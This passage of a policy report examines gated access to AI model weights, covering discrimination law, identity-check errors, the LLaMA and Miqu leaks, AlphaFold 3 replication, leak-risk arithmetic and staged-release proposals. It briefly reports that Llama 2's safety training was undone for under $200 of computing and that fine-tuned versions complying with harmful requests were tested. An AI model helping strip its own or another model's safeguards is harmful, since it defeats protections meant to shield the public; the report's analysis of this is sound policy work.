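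No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. The company persuaded a federal court in Texas to halt the proceedings by arguing that the administrative judges who hear such cases were appointed unconstitutionally. The Justice Department then dropped the complaint under the new Trump administration. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*, a judge dismissed it "with prejudice" in February 2025, so the department cannot bring it again. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) noted that the company holds lucrative government contracts.

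Employers still can't safely ignore the guidance. The Justice Department's *Settlements and Lawsuits* includes a November 2025 agreement with Jonal Laboratories, which had limited jobs to citizens and green-card holders without a valid reason. In June 2026 Whirlpool agreed to pay $125,000, plus up to $100,000 in back pay, in a case that began with a refugee's complaint. Platforms can be liable too. Georgia Tech paid $500,000 in 2023 for running a recruitment site where other employers posted ads that excluded noncitizens.

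Most recent cases, however, concern employers that preferred foreign workers. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million over claims that it had favoured visa holders (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations*, 2026). The Justice Department alleged that OpenAI had kept some jobs off its careers page and required paper applications for them. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026) counts 15 settlements within a year over citizenship discrimination in hiring. An AI laboratory therefore risks a complaint if it excludes refugees to protect its weights, and also if it recruits mainly abroad.

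### Vetting by contacts instead of passports

Excluding foreigners would seriously harm AI laboratories. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The June 2026 order against Anthropic also barred the company's own foreign employees from accessing the models it covered.

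Just Security recommends a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may see what. Defence contractors and chip makers have used such plans for decades. Most employees would need only a check of their status and a search of government lists. People who test whether unreleased models can help with weapons would be asked about their contacts abroad, and the few who could copy the weights would face the closest checks. The laboratory would also log what employees typed into its internal models and how the models responded.

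The questions about contacts come from the US rules on arms exports, which in some cases let a company screen foreign employees for ties to particular countries instead of judging them by nationality alone. Relevant ties include regular travel, business interests and continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens. This screening is a better test of risk than nationality, because it can clear a Chinese-born researcher who left as a child and flag an American with a paid position in Beijing. But it still burdens immigrants most. An immigrant who visits elderly parents in Shanghai every year has both regular travel and continuing contact, for reasons unrelated to espionage.

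Closer vetting can also conflict with privacy law. California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters, requires employers to disclose certain outside background investigations and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence assessment loses much of its value if its subject can read it. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive material and send the laboratory only a recommendation. The candidate would then have no easy way to correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone who has the same name.

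### Refusing customers in the United States

Section 1324b protects workers, so it does not help someone who wants to download a model or open an account. A refused customer in the United States might instead use Section 1981, which gives "all persons" within the country's jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Congress passed the first version in 1866 to protect freed slaves. In 1870 it replaced "citizens" with "all persons" in response to California laws against Chinese immigrants.

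Section 1981 covers private contracts, and it protects people who tried to make a contract as well as those who already have one. It has long protected noncitizens. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held, with one judge dissenting, that it also protects citizens when an employer prefers foreigners. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has taken the opposite view. The disagreement makes little difference to access rules that exclude foreigners, since even Meta accepted that the statute protects noncitizens.

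Banks have already faced discrimination claims similar to those that gated access could prompt. In 2017 a federal court in California let customers proceed with a case against Wells Fargo, which had refused loans to people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The law firm Venable (2017) warned other banks that the decision could create a new risk for them. In *Maystrenko v. Wells Fargo* (N.D. Cal. 2021), the bank had told a customer that it could not open accounts online for non-resident aliens and suggested visiting a branch. A developer might similarly give Americans an instant check and everybody else a slow manual one. In August 2025 a borrower with temporary permission to stay in the United States sued a New York credit union over a refused loan, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perez Fernandez v. Municipal Credit Union*.

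These cases do not establish that a nationality gate on a model is unlawful. The 2017 decision only allowed the claim to go ahead, and a refused customer must still prove that intentional discrimination caused the refusal. The statute also covers a free download only if it involves a contract, although a licence accepted by clicking might well count. Applicants abroad have a weaker claim because the statute covers people within US jurisdiction.

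Unlike the hiring statute, Section 1981 has no written exception for discrimination required by another law or a government order. A developer under a direct federal order to refuse foreigners would still have a strong defence, since Congress can treat citizens and foreigners differently if it has a rational reason. A developer is most exposed to a claim if it refuses foreign residents on its own initiative, because it expects controls that do not yet exist or wants to avoid the paperwork.

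### European customers and American rules

In the EU, the Geo-blocking Regulation limits how far sellers can treat customers differently based on nationality, residence or place of establishment. The European Union (2018) adopted it to stop online sellers from dividing up the single market. Irish consumers, for instance, should be able to buy what a French website offers to French consumers. Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, describes the basic duty as treating EU consumers in the same situation equally.

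The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) lists electronically supplied services, including cloud services, among the cases where a trader must offer the same terms. Hosted access to a model looks much like a cloud service, so a company that sold accounts to anyone in Germany but refused Romanians would probably need a legal justification.

The ban on different terms may not apply to model weights. It does not cover electronic services whose main feature is access to copyright-protected works, and whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. EU services law also generally covers services provided for payment, so a free research download may fall outside it.

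According to vLex's *Regulation (EU) 2018/302 On Geo-Blocking Now Applicable*, business customers can rely on the regulation if they buy for their own use on standard terms, but not if they negotiate individually. It would therefore not cover an individually negotiated contract with a vetted laboratory. Traders may also set conditions unrelated to nationality or residence, such as membership of an association, so a requirement to complete biosafety training would be easier to defend than a requirement to hold a Dutch passport.

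American export controls could force a developer to choose between breaking US law and risking a breach of the regulation. The regulation lets traders refuse customers when EU law, or a member state's law that complies with it, requires them to, but it has no such exception for US law. A company that followed a US order to serve customers in France and refuse those in Poland could therefore breach the regulation. Refusing every customer in the EU might be legally safer, because the company would then treat them all alike, but it would work against the regulation's aim of widening access.

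### Equal treatment between countries

Trade law binds governments, so a refused researcher cannot use it to sue a developer. The 1994 General Agreement on Trade in Services requires each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat services and suppliers from any other member no worse than those from any other country. In the sectors a member has agreed to open, it must also treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own.

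Both rules protect suppliers more clearly than customers. If the United States barred a Japanese-owned cloud company in Ohio from hosting a model that its American competitors could host, Japan could argue that its supplier was being treated worse. Japan would find it much harder to object to a rule that stopped American developers from selling access to people in Osaka, because those people are buyers and the restricted suppliers are American.

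The agreement also has a security exception. A government may take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as when the action concerns services that supply a military establishment or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel took a narrower view of the matching exception for goods. It held, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it.

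Under the panel's approach, a government could not justify permanently restricting access by nationality merely by citing security. But enforcement is weak. A government that loses can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019.

### GitHub and developers in sanctioned territories

In 2019, US sanctions limited the services that GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing program code, could provide in Iran, Syria, Crimea and some other places. That July, developers there found that they could no longer use private repositories (project folders closed to the public) or paid accounts, though they could still use public repositories. Anatoliy Kashkin, a Russian citizen in Crimea, was among those who lost access.

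GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company restricted users based on where they lived, not their nationality or ethnicity. This made the check fairer to Iranians abroad but less accurate, because GitHub had to infer residence from signs like internet addresses. Someone who logged in while visiting family in Tehran could look like a resident. Users could appeal by proving that they lived elsewhere, but this did not help people who lived in Iran, even if their work was harmless.

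Friedman also said GitHub did not believe the law allowed it to warn people in advance. Users could regain access to code in private repositories by making it public, so a student with a half-finished project had to either publish it or lose the copy on GitHub. As with the export rules' exclusion for published material, people could lawfully release openly what they were not allowed to share privately.

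In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a licence from the US Treasury to offer its full service in Iran, including private repositories and paid accounts. By then, the restrictions had been in place for about 18 months. The company said it had spent two years making its case. The licence shows that a government can correct an overbroad restriction without dropping its sanctions. But an Iranian student could not have made the application alone, because it required a large company with lawyers in Washington.

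There is little reason to think that the restrictions kept dangerous software from the Iranian government. Public code remained available, anyone could copy it to another server, and the private repositories held users' own work. A gate on powerful weights could at least withhold something the applicant did not already have.

### How banks drop expensive customers

A provider can exclude people even when no rule requires it. Banks' de-risking has especially affected charities and migrants. The Charity & Security Network reported in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. About 42% said they had carried cash when they could not send money through a bank.

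Remittance companies, which send migrants' earnings to their families, have had similar trouble. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of these companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. In 2013, Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a major channel for money to Somalia, where many families had no banks to use instead. Barclays was worried about money laundering, but it did not have to show that Dahabshiil had laundered any money.

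In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to refuse or drop customers. Careful checks on a small charity in Syria may cost more than the account will earn, and a mistake could lead to a large fine. It can therefore be rational for a bank to turn away thousands of honest customers.

De-risking can also make crime harder to trace. A charity that carries banknotes across a border leaves fewer records than one that makes a bank transfer. Similarly, if every hosted service refuses a researcher, they may run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider can see how they use it.

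An AI developer has the same incentive to drop customers who take a lot of work to check. Suppose that verifying a biologist in Boston takes ten minutes and verifying one in Khartoum takes two days of phone calls. If neither pays for access, the developer can save time by accepting applications only from countries where checks are easy. This policy would exclude nearly all Sudanese people, even if the developer held no view about them.

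### Applicants without papers

Some people cannot pass an identity check because they have no identity documents. The World Bank's Identification for Development programme estimated from 2021 data that about 850 million people lacked official identification, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many of them are children whose parents never registered their births.

This figure greatly overstates the number of people whom restrictions on access to weights would exclude. A person who can run a large model usually has a university affiliation or an employer, and almost certainly has some kind of official document. The estimate is more relevant to a hosted chatbot, which needs only a cheap phone. A government identity check on every user could exclude farmers and students who have never needed a passport.

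People who have identification can still fail an identity check, and counts of people without any identification do not include them. A refugee's passport may have expired, and asking the home government for a new one may be dangerous. Transgender people may carry cards with an old name or photograph. The checking software may support a French identity card but not a Chadian one.

### Errors in face verification

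Software that compares a selfie with the photograph on a document can make two kinds of mistake. A false match lets someone pass the check with another person's document, while a false non-match excludes the document's real owner.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Several programs from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs affect accuracy. False non-matches varied much less between groups.

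The larger differences in the study mean that impostors can more easily pass as members of minority groups, although people often cite the results as evidence that face checks exclude those groups. Members of these groups are harmed when a thief uses their documents. This is a security problem for the developer as well as a question of fairness, since an impostor could choose stolen documents from a group whose faces the software confuses.

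Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) measured exclusion more directly in *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics*. They tested five commercial products on 3,991 people, who photographed their identity documents and took selfies. Two products treated all demographic groups studied equally, within the study's margin of error. Another wrongly refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

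One of the products that treated groups equally still refused about 10.5% of legitimate users. At that rate, a million honest applicants would face about 105,000 wrongful refusals, compared with about 10,000 at the 1% error rate in the earlier banking illustration. Many would get through on a second try, but allowing retries would also help impostors. These products have probably improved since the tests, so a developer should test the version it plans to use on people like its own applicants.

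### Excluding fewer people

A developer can avoid many wrongful refusals by accepting more than one kind of evidence. A researcher without a passport might instead provide a supervisor's reference, a university email address and a list of publications. Someone whose selfie fails could speak to a staff member on a video call. These alternatives take staff time, and each gives impostors another way to pass. They also favour people who belong to institutions, so an independent researcher in a poor country may fail every version of the check.

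Appeals help when refused applicants can find out what went wrong. An applicant can act on "your document has expired" but not on "you do not meet our criteria." A developer may have to withhold details that would help someone cheat, but it can still set a deadline for an answer and send the case to a person who did not make the original decision. It should also count successful appeals by country and document type. If nine out of ten appeals by Kenyan applicants succeed, the check is probably faulty.

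Cryptography can reduce how much personal information a gate collects. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1985 that people could prove facts about themselves without revealing their names. Suppose a university signs a digital credential stating that a biologist works there and has completed biosafety training, and she keeps it on her phone. When she applies for access to a model, her phone produces a mathematical proof that a recognised university has signed a credential showing the required training. The developer can verify the proof without seeing her name, nationality or date of birth.

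Her phone can also produce a code that stays the same whenever she applies to that developer but differs for every other company. The developer can then recognise a second attempt after a refusal without knowing who she is, which would address the repeated attempts that weaken ordinary identity checks. Because the codes differ, two companies cannot combine their records to track her.

Anonymity makes tracing harder, however, because the developer has no name to give investigators if an applicant's copy of the weights appears online. The university could keep a sealed record that a court could order it to open, but applicants would then have to trust the university, much as the key escrow proposals of the 1990s would have required people to trust whoever held their keys. An applicant could also lend her phone to a colleague.

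Anonymous credentials don't make an unfair access rule fair. If only Americans are allowed access, an anonymous proof of citizenship protects their privacy but still excludes everyone else. People without identity documents would also need a university or government to issue the credential, and the issuer might ask for a birth certificate they have never had.

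## Gated downloads of weights, from LLaMA to AlphaFold 3

In February 2023 Meta released the language model LLaMA but let only approved researchers download its weights. About a week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. A gated model can also lose its exclusivity if somebody else trains an equivalent, as happened to Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3.

### The LLaMA leak

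Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, invited applications for access from industry research laboratories and people affiliated with academic, government or civil society organisations. Meta would decide case by case, and successful applicants could use the model only for noncommercial research. The largest of the four versions had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

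Meta restricted access to LLaMA's weights to "prevent misuse", but it also wanted many researchers, including those without large computers, to study problems such as bias and false statements. Each person it approved could do this research but could also leak the weights.

Meta granted access based on applicants' affiliation and purpose, but did not explain in the announcement how it would verify either. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked the company how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access, without giving the number of approvals.

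In early March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It is not publicly known whether the leaker was an approved researcher, someone who had lied on the form, or a friend of either.

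Meta's main remedy was copyright. US law lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material, and on 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of llama-dl. The owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice on 31 March, denying infringement. A website can then restore the material unless the complainant sues. If Meta had sued, it would have had to argue that copyright protects weights, which is legally unsettled.

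Removing these pages did nothing about the copies already on people's computers, and by mid-March hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops.

The senators thought Meta should have expected all this, but their examples of harm were mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it after it gave false and troubling answers. LLaMA would also write a letter from a fictitious son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators feared that fraud and spam would follow, but they did not cite a crime committed with the leaked weights. The leak is strong evidence about how long such a gate lasts, but it is only weak evidence about what happens when one fails, because LLaMA could do far less than the models developers worry about now.

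The leak did not help a small company that respected the noncommercial licence, because it could use neither the official copy nor the leaked one.

### From approval to acceptance

Meta dropped the case-by-case review when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Businesses could now use the model for free, and people who wanted the weights filled in a form and accepted a licence. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. Reviewing each request for five minutes would have taken 12,500 hours, a week's work for more than 300 people.

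Llama 2's main restrictions were now in its terms. According to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023), users could not employ the model for illegal purposes or to harass, mislead or defraud people. Fortune (2023) reported two commercial restrictions, which barred users from using the model to improve other large language models and required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta. Very few companies are that large, so the licence requirement was in effect an identity check aimed at Meta's biggest rivals.

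In September 2024, Meta added a regional exclusion to the licence for Llama 3.2, which gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the versions that process images. Meta blamed uncertainty about European regulation, and it repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025. The exclusion was not based on the risk of misuse by Europeans, and it mostly affected people who read and followed the licence. Europeans could still use products that somebody else had built with these models.

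Most of these models were lawfully available without Meta's form, because the Llama licences let other developers post copies of the weights if they include the agreement. Those copies should carry the same restrictions, but Tse and colleagues note that people who modify a model and upload it again do not reliably keep its use restrictions.

Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes two legal obstacles. If copyright does not protect weights, a licence based on copyright may be unenforceable. And even if the licence binds the first recipient, the developer may have no claim against someone who gets the model from that recipient. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that, as of December 2024, no developer was known to have gone to court over such terms, even where misuse was clear. Companies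 will probably comply anyway, because they have assets to lose and lawyers to review contracts, but fraudsters have less reason to worry about breaching a licence.

The best-known breach involves the Chinese military. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. Days later, Meta made Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors.

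Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the case in *Beyond the Binary* as evidence that licence terms give little practical security once weights are public. That seems right, but it is less clear that the Chinese military gained much. The model was already outdated, and the academic paper describing the researchers' tool doesn't prove that anyone deployed it. A stricter form might have screened out an applicant from the Academy of Military Science, but that applicant could then have downloaded a copy elsewhere.

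### How common gating is on Hugging Face

Most developers who gate their weights use the system built into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Approval is automatic by default. The user logs in, agrees to share a username and email address with the developer, accepts any conditions, and can download the files immediately. A developer can instead review each request by hand, and can add questions to the form. For several Llama models, Meta asked for the applicant's name, date of birth, country, employer and job title, and inferred an approximate location from the applicant's IP address.

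Access belongs to an individual account, so every member of a research group has to apply separately. Hugging Face does not compare applicants' answers with identity documents. The developer can withdraw an account's access, but this only prevents further downloads.

With this kind of gate, a developer can see who is interested in a model, keep a record that users accepted the terms, and possibly warn users about a flaw. Automatic approval offers about as much protection against misuse as MIT's questions did for PGP.

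*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) measured how often people download gated models, using Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. Paid, trained annotators recorded the access conditions of every model that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week. These 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads.

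In 2025, models that only required users to accept conditions made up 2.4% of the downloads in this sample, and models that also required them to share information made up another 1.2%, for a total of 3.6%. Gating increased in 2025 compared with all earlier years combined, which is the comparison Longpre and colleagues use when they describe it as increasing. But the share for models that only required accepting conditions was higher in 2024, at 3.3%.

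The figures measure the share of downloads, not the proportion of developers who use gates. They also provide little evidence about dangerous models, because half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with fewer than about 406 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest LLaMA.

The 3.6% probably also understates how many people use models that were first released behind a gate. Three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They convert models into convenient formats or compress them by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the models run on ordinary computers. One of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025 was a compressed copy of a small Llama 3.2 model. People who want a version that works on a laptop often have no reason to visit Meta's page, whether or not they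 object to its form.

### AlphaFold 3 and replication

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code or weights. Scientists could use a website that limited daily predictions and excluded most new drug molecules. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest, partly because other researchers could not check the results, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

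DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November. Anyone could download the code, but researchers had to apply for the weights, and DeepMind had full discretion over whom to approve. The terms restricted the weights to noncommercial work by or for organisations such as universities, research institutes and government bodies. Recipients could not share the weights or use the model's predictions to train a similar model. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, but excluding companies also protected Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with the model.

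Other developers had already started to reproduce AlphaFold 3. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Both initially restricted commercial use of their weights. Less than a week after DeepMind opened applications, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 with its weights and training code under a licence that allowed commercial use. They reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. A drug company that DeepMind would have refused could use a close substitute for free about six months after the original paper.

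These developers could train their own models without a leaked copy of the weights because the *Nature* paper described the method in detail and most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. Training also cost far less than it does for a leading language model. Keeping the weights secure was therefore not enough to protect DeepMind's lead.

A developer can reduce leaks by choosing recipients carefully and securing their computers, but it can delay replication only by withholding the method or the data. Withholding these would also keep other scientists from checking the work, and it fails if competitors find their own method. Replication takes skilled people and money, however. Misusers who lack these, such as a lone criminal, can download a leaked file but usually have to wait for somebody else to publish a reproduction.

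### The arithmetic of leaks

If each of n recipients independently has probability p of leaking the weights, the probability that none of them does is (1 - p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is therefore 1 - (1 - p)^n.

| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

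At p = 0.1%, 999 in 1,000 recipients will never leak the weights. That keeps the total risk below 10% with 40 laboratories but not with 1,000, for which p would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. With 100,000 recipients, the number of requests that Meta reported for LLaMA, p would have to be about one in a million, and no application form can select people that reliably.

Nobody has measured p. The LLaMA leak does not reveal it, because Meta has not said how many people had the weights at the time. The values in the table only illustrate how quickly the risk grows.

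The result depends heavily on whether the developer counts laboratories or people. Forty laboratories may sign the agreement, but if 25 people at each can copy the file, there are 1,000 possible leakers. At p = 0.1% per person, the risk of a leak is 63%, compared with 4% for 40 recipients. A developer can therefore reduce the risk as much by limiting who can copy the file inside each laboratory as by refusing whole laboratories.

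The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in any given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the first year and 39% within five years. Old weights may become less dangerous, but recipients also become careless with files they no longer use.

In practice, recipients are not equally careful, and one careless recipient can add more risk than all the others combined. If 39 laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a fortieth has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 52%. Leaks are also not fully independent. If all the laboratories store the weights with the same cloud company, a single break-in there could expose every copy. For a given p, this dependence makes at least one leak less likely than the formula predicts, because leaks tend to happen together. But the shared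 weakness may also raise p for every laboratory.

The formula also treats all leaks alike. LLaMA's leaker made the file available to everyone, whereas a spy who steals weights for one government may keep them secret. In that case, the developer might never learn of the theft, and ordinary criminals would gain nothing.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how long a gate will last. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights per year, the average wait for a first leak is about a year with 1,000 recipients and 25 years with 40. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If only a few dozen careful laboratories have access, a comparable open model will therefore probably appear before the weights leak. With thousands of recipients, a leak may come first.

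### Marked copies and locked hardware

A developer can try to lower p by giving each recipient a copy with its own small changes to the weights, too slight to noticeably affect the model's answers. If a copy appears online, the developer can use these changes to identify whose it was. A researcher who expects this has a good reason not to upload the file.

In January 2024, an unknown user posted a language model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a watermarked version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. The case also shows that weights can leak from a business customer with a contract, as well as from a large pool of applicants.

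Marks that distinguish each recipient's copy do little against outside theft, since they only identify the laboratory that was hacked. Tse and colleagues add that people can, with some effort, defeat current methods for identifying copies. Two recipients who compare their files might also find and remove the differences.

Secure hardware could lower p more directly. The developer would send encrypted weights that only approved chips could decrypt and run, so the recipient could use the model without ever holding a readable file. If this reduced p from 0.1% to 0.01%, the risk with 1,000 recipients would fall from 63% to about 10%. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-size model. They would also remove some of the benefits of sending weights, because researchers could inspect or retrain the model only if the hardware permitted it,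 and each permission would create another possible way to extract the weights.

### Proposals for staged and tiered release

Several organisations have proposed ways to release weights that fall between a closed model and an open download. Developers can widen access over time, in a staged release, or vary it according to who the user is or how capable the model is, in a tiered release. Tse and colleagues combine the two in a framework that allows full release of models in a "green zone", calls for restricted or staged release in a "yellow zone", and suspends release in a "red zone", where the risks are unacceptable. They recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after removing its safeguards.

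Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or independent safety institutes assign models to tiers. These bodies would rate a model's capability, its ability to act without supervision, the field where it will be used, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. A model sold for education could not qualify for the lowest tier if tests showed it could carry out cyberattacks.

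Özcan and colleagues propose restricting downloads to credentialed researchers for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific benefits. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a staged release that starts with hosted access for a limited group. The company would then open hosted access to the public and, if the evidence supported it, release the weights. Before the weights were released, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's computers while the company watched for misuse.

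| Proposal | Models behind the gate | What the recipient has to provide | Can the recipient download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues, yellow zone | Those with risks that are tolerable only with extra safeguards | Evidence of being a suitable researcher, auditor or user | In some versions |
| Toh and Jain, upper part of Tier 2 | Substantial capability, below the frontier | Registration, proof of identity, acceptance of use terms | In some versions |
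| Toh and Jain, Tier 3 | At or near the frontier | A legitimate need and an organisation that accepts responsibility | No |
| Özcan and colleagues | Above a safety threshold, with clear scientific benefit | Research credentials and adequate security | Yes, though some users would get only a closed test environment |
| Thinking Machines | Any model not yet ready for open release | Vetting as a defender or safety researcher in the early stages | Only once the evidence supports open release |

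The second tier of Toh and Jain's proposal is inconsistent. It requires identified users, recorded use and a way to intervene, but it also allows gated downloads, which they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper rule out both recording and intervention. All three requirements can be met only if the model stays hosted.

Toh and Jain's main evidence is that safeguards are easy to remove. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals after release, but it does not show that identity checks would keep the weights from people who want to remove those safeguards. The evidence for staged release can be even weaker. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study based partly on interviews, the idea of staged release comes from one interviewee.

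Özcan and colleagues point to a working precedent in medical research. The American database dbGaP and the British project UK Biobank hold genetic and health information. To get access, researchers must apply through an institution, describe their project and accept security rules. These systems show that an organisation can vet thousands of scientists without stopping their research. But *Beyond the Binary* does not report how often such data leak, which a developer would need to know to estimate p. UK Biobank has since moved most researchers to an online platform where they analyse the data without downloading them, so the precedent increasingly supports hosted access.

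Thinking Machines provides the most detailed tests, but they supported releasing weights without a gate. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company had four outside organisations test both the models and versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned versions were no more useful for weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that release would add little risk. It says it has not settled what evidence would justify moving a more dangerous model from one stage of release to the next, or what should halt the process.

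OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to generate fake news. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and shared the largest with a few research groups before publishing it. In August, two graduate students published their own reproduction of the largest version. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study how well they could detect the model's writing, but the lack of evidence of misuse doesn't show that the staged release worked, because the model may not have been dangerous.

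A more recent staged release involved GLM-5.3, a model capable of hacking. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which had trained it to find software vulnerabilities, announced it on 14 August 2026. Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence.

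Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of structured access, but Z.ai helped write their framework, so it is not a neutral judge of its own release. The two-week delay could give defenders time to repair software before attackers had the model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. The benefit of the delay depends on how many of these the projects had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the time the weights came out. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, who would have struggled to repair a long list of flaws in two weeks.

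## The 2025 US rule on exporting model weights

Meta, Google DeepMind and Z.ai each designed their own access controls, but in January 2025 the US government tried to impose controls on the most powerful closed models, whoever had made them. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced computer chips and added model weights to the items that need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in the last week of the Biden administration and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Trump administration abandoned it before that date, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

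### Which weights needed a licence

The rule added category 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) mathematical operations. BIS chose this measure because more computation in training generally produces a more capable model. It promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

A developer could estimate a model's total operations by counting six per weight for every piece of training data, a formula BIS worked out for a very simple network. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion word fragments would then take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. With 34 trillion fragments, the model would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations and need a licence.

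Operations used for fine-tuning counted towards the total, and sometimes those used to train another model did too. Suppose a developer spent 2 × 10^25 operations training a small model, mainly on private text generated by a closed model that had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model's total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so exporting it would require a licence. Without this provision, developers could have transferred much of a large model's ability to a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

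BIS set the threshold just above most models of the time. It thought controls on weaker models would fail because their weights were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. But a fixed threshold would have become outdated, as the 40-bit limit on encryption did. When training methods improve, developers can reach the same dangerous ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

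### A gate based on headquarters

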